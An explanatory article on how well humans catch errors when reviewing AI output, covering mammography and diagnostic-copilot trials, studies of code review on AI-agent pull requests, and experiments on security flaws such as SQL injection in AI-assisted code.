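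*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
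|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, which implies that nearly nine out of ten examinations in the AI group had only one reader. Yet that group did better than the one in which two people read every examination. A lower threshold alone can't explain the gain, because it would have produced more false alarms.

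The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise interval cancers by 20% or more, and they succeeded. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Interval cancers help show whether screening is finding the dangerous tumours, and this result is reassuring but not conclusive. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen, and some might never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

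A different Swedish study, by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, replaced one of the two radiologists with AI as an independent reader. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that this matched double reading by two radiologists and reduced false positives. AI alone also matched the two radiologists.

AI has also helped in colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with AI and 40.4% without. Most of the additional adenomas were small. In a trial by Wang and colleagues with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Because both trials randomly assigned patients, their evidence of a benefit is stronger than the evidence of lost skill from the Polish before-and-after comparison.

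### How a team can gain while its reviewer catches little

These trials are consistent with the experiments on wrong advice, because the trials measured results across all patients, most of whom the AI presumably judged correctly, while the experiments focused on the cases it got wrong. An invented example shows how both can be true.

Suppose 100 women have cancers that are visible on a mammogram. A radiologist working alone finds 70 of them, and an AI system marks 85 and misses 15. At the rates from the eye-tracking study, she would find about 11 of those 15 without the AI but only 6 with it, so five more of these women would go undiagnosed. But suppose she also finds 80 of the 85 marked cancers, compared with 59 on her own. Her total then rises from 70 to 86, even though her catch rate on the AI's misses falls from 71% to 39%. If her rates stayed the same, she would find more cancers without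 the AI only if it missed more than about 44 of the 100.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. The doctor could see an AI assistant's suggestions in 140 consultations. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the software hid them. Doctors could name up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those with hidden suggestions.

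Hiding some of the AI's suggestions shows how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer. When the AI was wrong, 57% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched its answer if they could see it (29 of 51), and 40% matched if it was hidden (19 of 47). Much of the apparent automation bias may therefore be mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. The mammography experiment and the simulation with drafted replies had no such comparison, so their results don't show how many errors came from following the AI.

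When the AI was right, 82% of first diagnoses matched its answer if doctors could see it, and 64% if they could not. Seeing the answer made doctors about 17 percentage points more likely to give it, whether it was right or wrong. They did better overall with the answer visible because the AI was right in almost two-thirds of the consultations, and there is little sign that they could tell when it was right. The samples are small, and the difference for wrong answers could be due to chance. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it had no reference sources to consult.

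The gain was concentrated in the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 percentage points worse with the AI, although Cusacovich and colleagues treat this as a finding to test further. If it holds up, it matters for everyday sign-off, because most messages in a doctor's inbox are probably easy.

It can also be hard to tell a useful second look from deference. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a rating after seeing the AI's output. They said about equally often that it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. The change looks the same on the record either way, but only a resident who looked at the image again is likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

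The test of a sign-off is whether the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, since a team that beats a doctor working alone may still do worse than the AI. MASAI compared AI-supported radiologists with pairs of radiologists, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists removed. Where researchers have compared doctors using AI with the AI alone, the doctors have often failed to improve on it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These doctors seem to have made too little use of good advice. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone.

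In the mammography experiment, a radiologist who copied every AI suggestion for the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. The accuracy rates that Dratsch and colleagues reported imply that inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time, moderately experienced readers 64% and very experienced readers 71%. Only the very experienced group did better than copying the AI, by about one percentage point.

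## Human review of AI-written code

A developer can run a program to see what it does, whereas a doctor can rarely test a diagnosis before signing it. Otherwise, reviewing a pull request is much like approving a drafted reply. It is usually a primed check, because the reviewer starts from finished code and a description of why it is right.

### What the reviewer sees and has to know

A code review tool mainly shows the lines that a change adds and removes, along with a description of the change and the results of automated tests. The reviewer can comment on a line, ask for a correction or approve the change.

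Suppose the clinic's messaging software looks up each patient's medicines in a pharmacy database and crashes whenever the database is down. An AI agent, a system that can write a change and open a pull request by itself, fixes the crash by adding three lines of code that return an empty list when the lookup fails. All the tests pass. But elsewhere in the program, an empty list means that the patient takes no medicines. The next time the database fails, the doctor will see an empty medication list for a patient who takes warfarin.

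The three lines look harmless. To catch the fault, the reviewer needs to know that the change should tell the doctor the list is unavailable, and how the surrounding system behaves, including which other code uses the list. It also helps to know how such code tends to fail. A developer who has seen a hidden error cause a worse one later will be suspicious of any fix that makes an error message disappear.

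Bugs that nobody could infer from the changed lines alone may be more common in company software than in open-source projects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,800 pull requests with known bugs. The 800 from a large company's private code had far more bugs of this kind, and the AI reviewers did worse on those 800. A human colleague may know the project better, but only after working on that part of it.

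Code review began as a formal inspection with assigned roles and meetings. Today, one or a few colleagues usually comment online when they have time. They mostly find problems with how easy the code would be to understand and maintain. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, cite an earlier study by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which such problems made up 77% of the issues that reviewers raised, while the other 23% were about code that did the wrong thing.

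Reviewers also missed a lot before AI was involved. In a study by Tufano and colleagues, developers who reviewed small programs without AI found a median of 50% of the planted issues. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 participants, reviewers were more likely to find a bug in a file they saw early than in one they saw late.

### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to find out what happens when a developer starts from a review that an AI has already written. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience, all but one of them working professionals. The researchers planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs, in programs of 75 to 528 lines. People had written most of the code, so the experiment tests the effect of an AI's review, not of AI authorship.

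The developers completed 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In the first, they worked without AI. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves but presented it as automatic, to imitate a perfect future tool.

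| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, issues the developer added (mean) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines of code that drew a comment | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

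ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had kept those and found half of the rest, the same share they found when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. Instead they reached 50% and added few planted issues to those ChatGPT had listed.

One likely reason is that they looked mainly at the code ChatGPT had commented on. Developers who had an AI review mostly stayed with the places it mentioned, while those without AI commented on a wider range of lines, which varied from one developer to another. The issues ChatGPT missed may also have been ones that people find hard to spot.

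The longer reviews were not much more useful. Two developers from outside the experiment rated each issue from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious enough to block the change). The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the additional ones ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments praised a method and suggested explaining it better, although the code was already clear. But ChatGPT missed a planted bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

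The AI reviews did not save time either. Developers took longer with them on average, though the difference could be due to chance. Even with the complete review, they had to read each comment and check it against the code.

With only 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect on the planted issues. The results are compatible with ChatGPT's review halving or doubling the odds of finding a given issue. Reviewers also needed no knowledge of a larger system, and AI reviewers have improved since GPT-4. The best one that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 found 72% of the known bugs in open-source code within its first five comments. A better tool would increase the share of faults that the final review reports, but developers will rarely catch the faults it misses if they still look mainly where it points.

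However, Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which seeing existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the developer has finished their own, to keep the extra findings without narrowing the search. This would make the developer's review independent of the AI's comments, but it would not save time.

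### What the records of pull requests show

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects on GitHub. GitHub's public records showed no review for 61% of them. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments, and a human visibly took part in only 16% of the pull requests.

These figures make human review look rare, but a comparison within the same projects gives a different impression. The last two columns of the table cover only projects with pull requests from both agents and people in the data.

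| | Agents' requests, all projects | Agents' requests, shared projects | People's requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 39% | 71% | 65% |
| A human took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |
| Share of comments by humans | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| Share of human comments that instruct an AI agent | 28% | 26% | 2% |

In the shared projects, humans took part in agents' pull requests about as often as in those written by other people. In the remaining projects, judging from the figures, humans visibly took part in only about 10% of agents' requests. The low overall figure therefore seems to depend more on which projects use agents than on whether an agent wrote the change. Humans took part differently, though. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions, such as telling an agent to fix a failing test, and the rest included approvals as brief as "lgtm" ("looks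 good to me").

A missing comment also doesn't prove that nobody read the code. A maintainer (someone who runs the project) can read every line and approve the change without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues had to count that as no review. The developer who asked the agent for the change may also have read and tested it before opening the pull request. But a person can also write "lgtm" without reading any code, so we can't tell from the records how many of these sign-offs were rubber stamps.

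It is hard to decide whether the developer who gave an agent its task counts as an independent reviewer of the agent's code. That developer didn't write the code, but asked for it and may want it finished. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that this developer was the only person who examined the change in 40% of agents' pull requests. In 21.5% of human pull requests, nobody independent of the author examined the change. Agents' changes therefore get more independent review than people's if the developer counts as independent, and less if not.

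Agarwal and colleagues also followed the same projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests (those that had become part of the code base) had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for humans' pull requests, about 14%. Developers in these projects seem to have trusted agents' code at first and later checked it like anyone else's. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers became less careful with practice, approving more and commenting less.

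*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also points to less review in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans typically reviewed pull requests with signs of AI use 8 percentage points less often than those without, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which suggests they paid less attention to each line.

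Pull request histories are also hard to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the histories of 717 agent pull requests that they classed as human-reviewed. Of the 364 that were merged, 79% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a correction or made one. This could mean that the code was good, that reviewers approved it without checking it carefully, or that someone had already corrected it before opening the pull request.

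A project that uses its rejection rate as a catch rate could overstate how many errors its reviewers catch by nearly three times. Peralta and colleagues could see that the agent's work had failed, for example because it broke a test, in only 36% of 353 rejected pull requests. Another 31% had closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% showed no reason.

When humans do comment on agents' code, they seem to put more work into reviewing it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations about specific blocks of changed code in 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when an agent had written the code than when a person had.

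This is consistent with the finding that most agents' pull requests have no recorded review, because Zhong and colleagues counted only code that someone had commented on. The extra rounds could mean that agents' code has more faults, that reviewers find it harder to understand, or that reviewers had to repeat instructions an agent didn't follow. The longer conversations are a sign of effort, but the study didn't measure how many faults reviewers caught.

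Agents rarely checked one another's code independently in these records. In 94% of the 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, the agent was reviewing its own. Projects merged 45% of pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only humans had commented on, according to *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026). The gap may have little to do with review quality, since people probably comment more on changes they intend to use.

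### What convinces a reviewer

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 developers from 31 countries about what makes them approve a change. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

| | Person's change | AI's change |
|---|---|---|
| **What most often justifies approval** | | |
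| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28% | 55% |
| An explanation from the author, or from whoever prompted the AI | 16% | 9% |
| **What the reviewer does about a remaining doubt** | | |
| Asks for specific evidence before approving | 45% | 29% |
| Approves and records the doubt | 20% | 5% |
| Blocks the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19% | 44% |

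Reviewers rely partly on what they know about the author when a person wrote the change. When asked what shapes their initial trust, 78% chose the author's track record. For difficult logic, 53% said they trust the author's reasoning, but only 15% said they trust an AI's output if the tests pass. For AI-written changes, 58% looked to the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and 32% looked to the tool's reputation.

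In their answers about tests, reviewers were more likely to run or inspect them when an AI had written the change (65% compared with 52%), but less likely to accept them as sufficient reason to approve it. This makes sense if the AI also wrote the tests. In the clinic example, the agent could add a test that checks whether the program returns an empty list when the database is down, which would pass because it repeats the mistake in the code.

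Some of these habits, such as working through the critical cases or running the code, could help a reviewer tell faulty changes from sound ones. But blocking a change whenever a doubt remains, by itself, only lowers the threshold for rejection, so it would stop more sound changes along with the faulty ones. The survey didn't test whether stricter reviewers catch more faulty changes.

People may also behave differently from what they report. The survey always asked about human changes first, with the AI version of each question on the same page, which may have encouraged contrasting answers. In experiments that change only the code's label, reviewers treat human and AI code with a smaller difference or none. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as a person's or an AI's. The label had no clear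 effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, whoever they thought had written it.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found that an AI label didn't change how reviewers rated identical code or its author, but a label giving the author's seniority changed both. Knowing that an AI wrote the code may still affect how people check it. In Tang and colleagues' study of 28 students, described by Rahman and colleagues, those who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

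Comments in AI-written code can also influence how programmers use it. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a programming problem, some with explanatory comments and some without. The comments affected how closely the programmers' own answers followed the AI's, regardless of their expertise. The experiment didn't test whether programmers noticed errors, but it suggests that the way AI code is presented influences experienced programmers too.

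*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, reports that respondents did not reject AI-written changes on principle. Before spending time on one, though, many wanted a limited scope, reasons grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change and test it, which the contributor could have done more easily.

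That person matters because the reviewer of AI-written code may otherwise have nobody to ask. Of the 158 respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve and explained why, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project. About 30% mentioned unclear intent, and a similar share said the code looks right but isn't. Any of these problems could cause a reviewer to miss the fault in the clinic's software. A colleague who had written the three lines could explain what an empty list was supposed to mean, but the person who prompted the agent may never have thought about it.

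### Approval without full understanding

Many developers approve AI-written changes that they don't fully understand, according to the *LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026*, which is based on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. It sells an AI code review tool, so it benefits if human review looks inadequate.

According to VentureBeat's article on the survey (Kerner, 2026), only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Yet 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes into the codebase.

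A reviewer doesn't always need to understand every line of a change, such as one to the colour of a button, and developers may not follow every detail of a colleague's code either. But in the clinic example, a reviewer who understood only that the change was meant to stop the crash would approve it, because the fault lies in a detail, the empty list, and in how other code uses it. Only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system, and 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

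The survey also asked who is responsible if one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who had requested the change and 14% chose the person who had approved it. If respondents would say the same when a human reviews the code, the approver may have less reason to look for faults than a doctor whose name is on the reply.

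### Whether reviewers will keep the skill to review

Developers often learn to find faults by writing code, watching it fail and working out why. If an AI writes and fixes the code, they may get less of this practice and become worse at reviewing. Experienced developers could lose the skill, and beginners might never acquire it.

Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions about code review, and found two worries. Many writers thought people learn to review by learning to code, and one asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Some also feared a vicious circle, in which hurried reviews teach developers less about the code and make their next reviews worse. They called the result "comprehension debt", meaning that a team depends on code that no member understands well enough to repair.

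Other writers thought that reviewing AI-written code trains people to notice subtle bugs. Both views could be right, because developers probably learn from tracing how each change could fail but not from checking only that the tests pass. Some also thought that AI tools could make reviewers more capable by handling routine checks.

These are opinions, and some of the writers sell AI tools or may have used AI to write their posts. Agarwal and colleagues treat the claims as hypotheses that others should test. Those tests should measure how well people find faults without help. A researcher could randomly assign beginners to learn an unfamiliar programming tool with or without an AI assistant, then give everyone code with seeded errors and no assistant. Counting the tasks each group finished with AI would not measure this skill, because the assistant could make up for what the beginners hadn't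 learned.

The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial also did better with AI, but it is not clear that they learned anything lasting. Programming may differ, since a developer can ask an assistant to explain why code fails as well as to replace it. Two beginners using the same tool could therefore learn very different amounts, depending on whether they try to understand the fault before accepting the fix.

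## Security flaws in code written with an AI assistant

Security flaws are easy to miss in a review because the program still works when people use it as intended, which is what ordinary tests check. A flaw usually shows only when an attacker does something the developer never thought of, so the reviewer has to anticipate the attack to catch the flaw.

### A flaw that passes the tests

Suppose an AI agent adds a page where the clinic's patients can read their messages. The program takes a patient number from the page's web address and looks up the messages in a database. The agent might build the database query by joining pieces of text, as in this Python code:

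```python
query = "SELECT * FROM messages WHERE patient_id = '" + patient_id + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

For patient 4471, the query fetches the messages of patient 4471, and the tests pass. But an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` into the address in place of a number. The database then receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM messages WHERE patient_id = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Because '1' always equals '1', every message in the database meets the condition, and the attacker can read them all. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of database queries. The safe form looks much the same:

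```python
query = "SELECT * FROM messages WHERE patient_id = ?"
db.execute(query, (patient_id,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the patient number, which the program now sends separately from the query. The database therefore treats whatever the attacker types as a value to look up and never as part of the command. No patient has the number `' OR '1'='1`, so the page stays empty.

To tell the two versions apart, a reviewer has to know that the database can't separate the developer's text from the visitor's once the program has joined them, and that a placeholder keeps them separate. They also have to know that the patient number comes from outside, which may be clear only from another file. In some Python libraries, the safe and unsafe forms differ by little more than a comma in place of a percent sign. A developer who knows the pattern can reject the first version in seconds,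 but even an hour of study may not stop someone unfamiliar with it from approving the code.

Even the safe version may have another flaw, because it doesn't check that the number belongs to the logged-in patient. Unless another part of the program does, a patient could read a neighbour's messages by typing in the neighbour's number. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, because the flaw is a missing check.

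### How many reviewers find a planted flaw

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) planted a query like the unsafe one in a Java program for managing employees' vacations. They asked 146 people to review the code without mentioning security. Of these reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Eighty got the version with the SQL injection flaw. The other 66 got a version with a different flaw that a user could exploit: it accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense.

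Of the 80 reviewers, 52 (65%) found the injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the less familiar flaw, the problem with negative numbers. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 found the injection and 7 found the problem with negative numbers. The remaining 45 of the 66 never found it, even though they knew the code contained a vulnerability. Some had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

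SQL injection and the unchecked negative number both come from trusting what a user types, and their fixes are similar. Reviewers can recognise SQL injection by its pattern because textbooks cover it widely, but to find the negative-number flaw they have to ask what a dishonest employee might enter. The missing login check on the clinic's page is probably more like the negative-number flaw.

A follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether telling reviewers to look for security problems helps. The researchers gave 150 people 160 lines of Java for registering users, with two planted flaws. The program wrote the user's email address and password to a log file when an error occurred. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

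| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a checklist of 22 items | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen to fit the code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the catch rate was 12% without the instruction and 54% with it. The paper reports an eightfold increase, which refers to the odds of catching a flaw. The share of flaws caught was about four and a half times as high, which is still a very large effect for one sentence of instruction.

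Many of these reviewers evidently knew enough to find the flaws but weren't looking for them. Those who missed the password in the log most often said that they were concentrating on other things, such as readability. A few of those who missed MD5 thought that security was somebody else's job. In a survey for *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), most developers mentioned security only after the researchers asked about it.

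A similar instruction to airport officers mostly made them more likely to stop a bag, harmless or not. Braz and colleagues counted only the planted flaws, so we don't know how many harmless lines their reviewers flagged. But reviewers got credit only for identifying the actual flaw, which takes more than a general readiness to object, so the instruction probably changed what they looked at. Its effect might wear off if it appeared on every pull request.

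Even with the instruction, about half of the reviewers missed the password in the log and about four in ten missed MD5. Those who missed MD5 usually didn't know it was unsafe. A checklist can remind reviewers to ask whether a method is secure, but it can't supply the knowledge they need to answer. One reviewer who had a checklist thought MD5 "was a good choice".

### Experience and practice

Years of professional experience did not clearly predict who would find the flaws in either experiment. In the first, people who reviewed code more often did better, as did those who said they think about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. In the second, thinking about vulnerabilities while coding helped with the password in the log but not clearly with MD5. Reviewers who took longer or had fewer interruptions were also more likely to find the password. With about 150 people each, the experiments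 could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience.

The only uninstructed reviewer who found the password in the log worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about card numbers in log files, so this person had practice with almost the same flaw. As with radiologists who read many mammograms, what a reviewer has seen recently may matter more than their years in the profession.

Security reviewers had low catch rates before AI coding assistants existed. According to Braz and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) found that people were relatively ineffective at reviewing web applications that contained SQL injection vulnerabilities. Edmundson and colleagues considered manual review expensive because several people may have to read the same code before one finds the vulnerability. Extra reviewers help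 only if they know about different attacks.

### When developers write code with an assistant

These experiments involved no AI, but a developer who uses an AI assistant is also a reviewer. The developer has to decide whether to accept, change or discard each suggestion, usually before any colleague sees the code.

In the best-known experiment on security flaws in AI-assisted code, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people two hours to finish a set of programming tasks (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2023). Most were students, and 15% were professionals. A randomly chosen 33 could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the internet and knew that the tasks were related to security.

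| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify it (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

For example, one participant used the assistant to write code for signing a message. The code was insecure but otherwise correct, except for a missing line that kept it from running. The participant added the line, wrote some tests, and submitted the answer when they passed. The usual flaw in this task was a poor source of random numbers, which came from the library the assistant had chosen. Ordinary tests don't catch this flaw because they check only whether the signature is valid.

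On the database task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code that was open to SQL injection. For the unassisted group, the paper gives 7% in its text but 21% in its table of results. That group had 14 people, so the two figures amount to one person and three, and a difference of two people can change how the groups compare.

The overall evidence is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). No single task showed a clear effect after correction for multiple tests, although results on four of the five tasks still pointed towards less secure answers with the assistant.

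On every task, the assisted group also rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the unassisted group did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. A confident developer will probably submit the code without asking the reviewer to look closely at the encryption, as a developer with doubts might.

### What the successful participants did differently

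Perry and colleagues compared each final answer written with the assistant to the closest thing the assistant had produced, and found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. On the folder task, participants with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 out of 5, while those with insecure answers rated it at 4.0.

They also did better when they specified the task clearly, wrote the first line of a function for the assistant to complete, or had it write small helper functions. Some others pasted the assistant's output back in as the next request and repeated this until the program worked, which often kept a flaw in the code. People with security experience copied less. On the database task, they copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for the rest.

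Participants could also change the assistant's "temperature", a setting that controls how varied its answers are. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. More varied answers might have included a better one, or the people who changed the setting may have been better programmers.

The same caution applies to the other habits, since nobody assigned them at random. A programmer who knows that a shortcut inside the permitted folder can lead to a file outside it will distrust and edit code that ignores shortcuts. That knowledge explains both the low trust and the secure answer. Telling someone without it to trust less and edit more might not make their code more secure.

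### A different result in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found no such harm. They gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory directly and small mistakes can let an attacker take over a program. Of the 58 students who submitted code, half had an assistant, based on a smaller version of Codex, that suggested the next few lines as they typed. Three researchers read all the code without knowing who had used the assistant.

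The assisted students had slightly fewer severe flaws per line of code but slightly more per function (2.21 compared with 2.09, counting only functions that would run). Both can be true because the assisted students wrote more code.

Sandoval and colleagues tested whether they could rule out an increase of more than 10% in severe flaws per line with an assistant. They chose the 10% limit in advance, following a convention from medical trials. They narrowly ruled out such an increase for all functions that would run (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to for those that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). People often wrongly cite the study as finding 10% more security bugs with an assistant, as Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) do in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*.

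The students did accept flawed suggestions. One common flaw was storing the memory address of an item's name instead of copying the name, so the program might later read that memory after its contents had changed. Of the 24 assisted students who made this mistake, 17 first saw it in a suggestion. But the students wrote about 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the assistant's code was about as flawed as theirs.

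Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their C task, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The assistant may have done more harm in the Python and JavaScript tasks because security there often depended on one choice, such as which encryption library to use or whether to use a placeholder. Someone working alone might read the library's documentation and find a warning, but that step is easy to skip when the assistant gives a ready answer. In C, people have to check almost every use of memory, and the students in both groups kept forgetting to, so the assistant had little good practice to displace.

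The tools and conditions also differed. Sandoval's assistant offered short completions inside the student's own code, while Perry's participants could request a whole solution in a separate window and copy it. Sandoval's students had two weeks, compared with two hours for Perry's participants. Differences between the participants probably explain less of the difference in results, since both groups were mostly students, although Sandoval's came largely from courses where they should already have used C.

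The results also depend on how security was measured. Perry and colleagues asked whether a whole answer was secure, so one serious flaw was enough to fail it, whereas Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line, so a long program with one flaw scored well. In a third experiment, by Asare and colleagues, 25 people solved two problems in C. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot assistant improved security on the harder problem.

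### Professionals who knew that security counted

Students may care less about security than professional developers do. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professionals from a freelancing site and told them that the researchers would judge their code for both function and security. Each developer did one task with Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other, harder task was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account with the user's permission but without their password.

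| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection task: working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Connection task: average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Gmail task: working programs | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Gmail task: average time | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Fully secure programs on either task | 0 | 0 |
| Connection task: developers who thought their code was secure | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
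| Gmail task: developers who thought their code was secure | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |

Copilot doubled the number of working Gmail programs but made no clear difference to security. In the connection task, all 44 developers left out the check that a server's certificate belonged to the server they wanted to reach. Their programs could check only that the certificate was genuine, so an attacker with a genuine certificate for another site could pose as the server.

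Only three of the 44 accepted every certificate, genuine or not. The Java library checks that a certificate is genuine unless the programmer turns that check off, but it checks the name only if the programmer asks it to. The developers' code was mostly secure where the library ran the check automatically and insecure where they had to know to request it. A reviewer would have the same difficulty with the missing name check as with the clinic's missing login check.

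A program missing even one safeguard did not count as "fully secure." Because every program failed, the result can't show whether Copilot made the developers' code more or less secure. The counts of individual flaws suggest it made little difference. For example, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it used an outdated version of the encryption standard or didn't specify a version.

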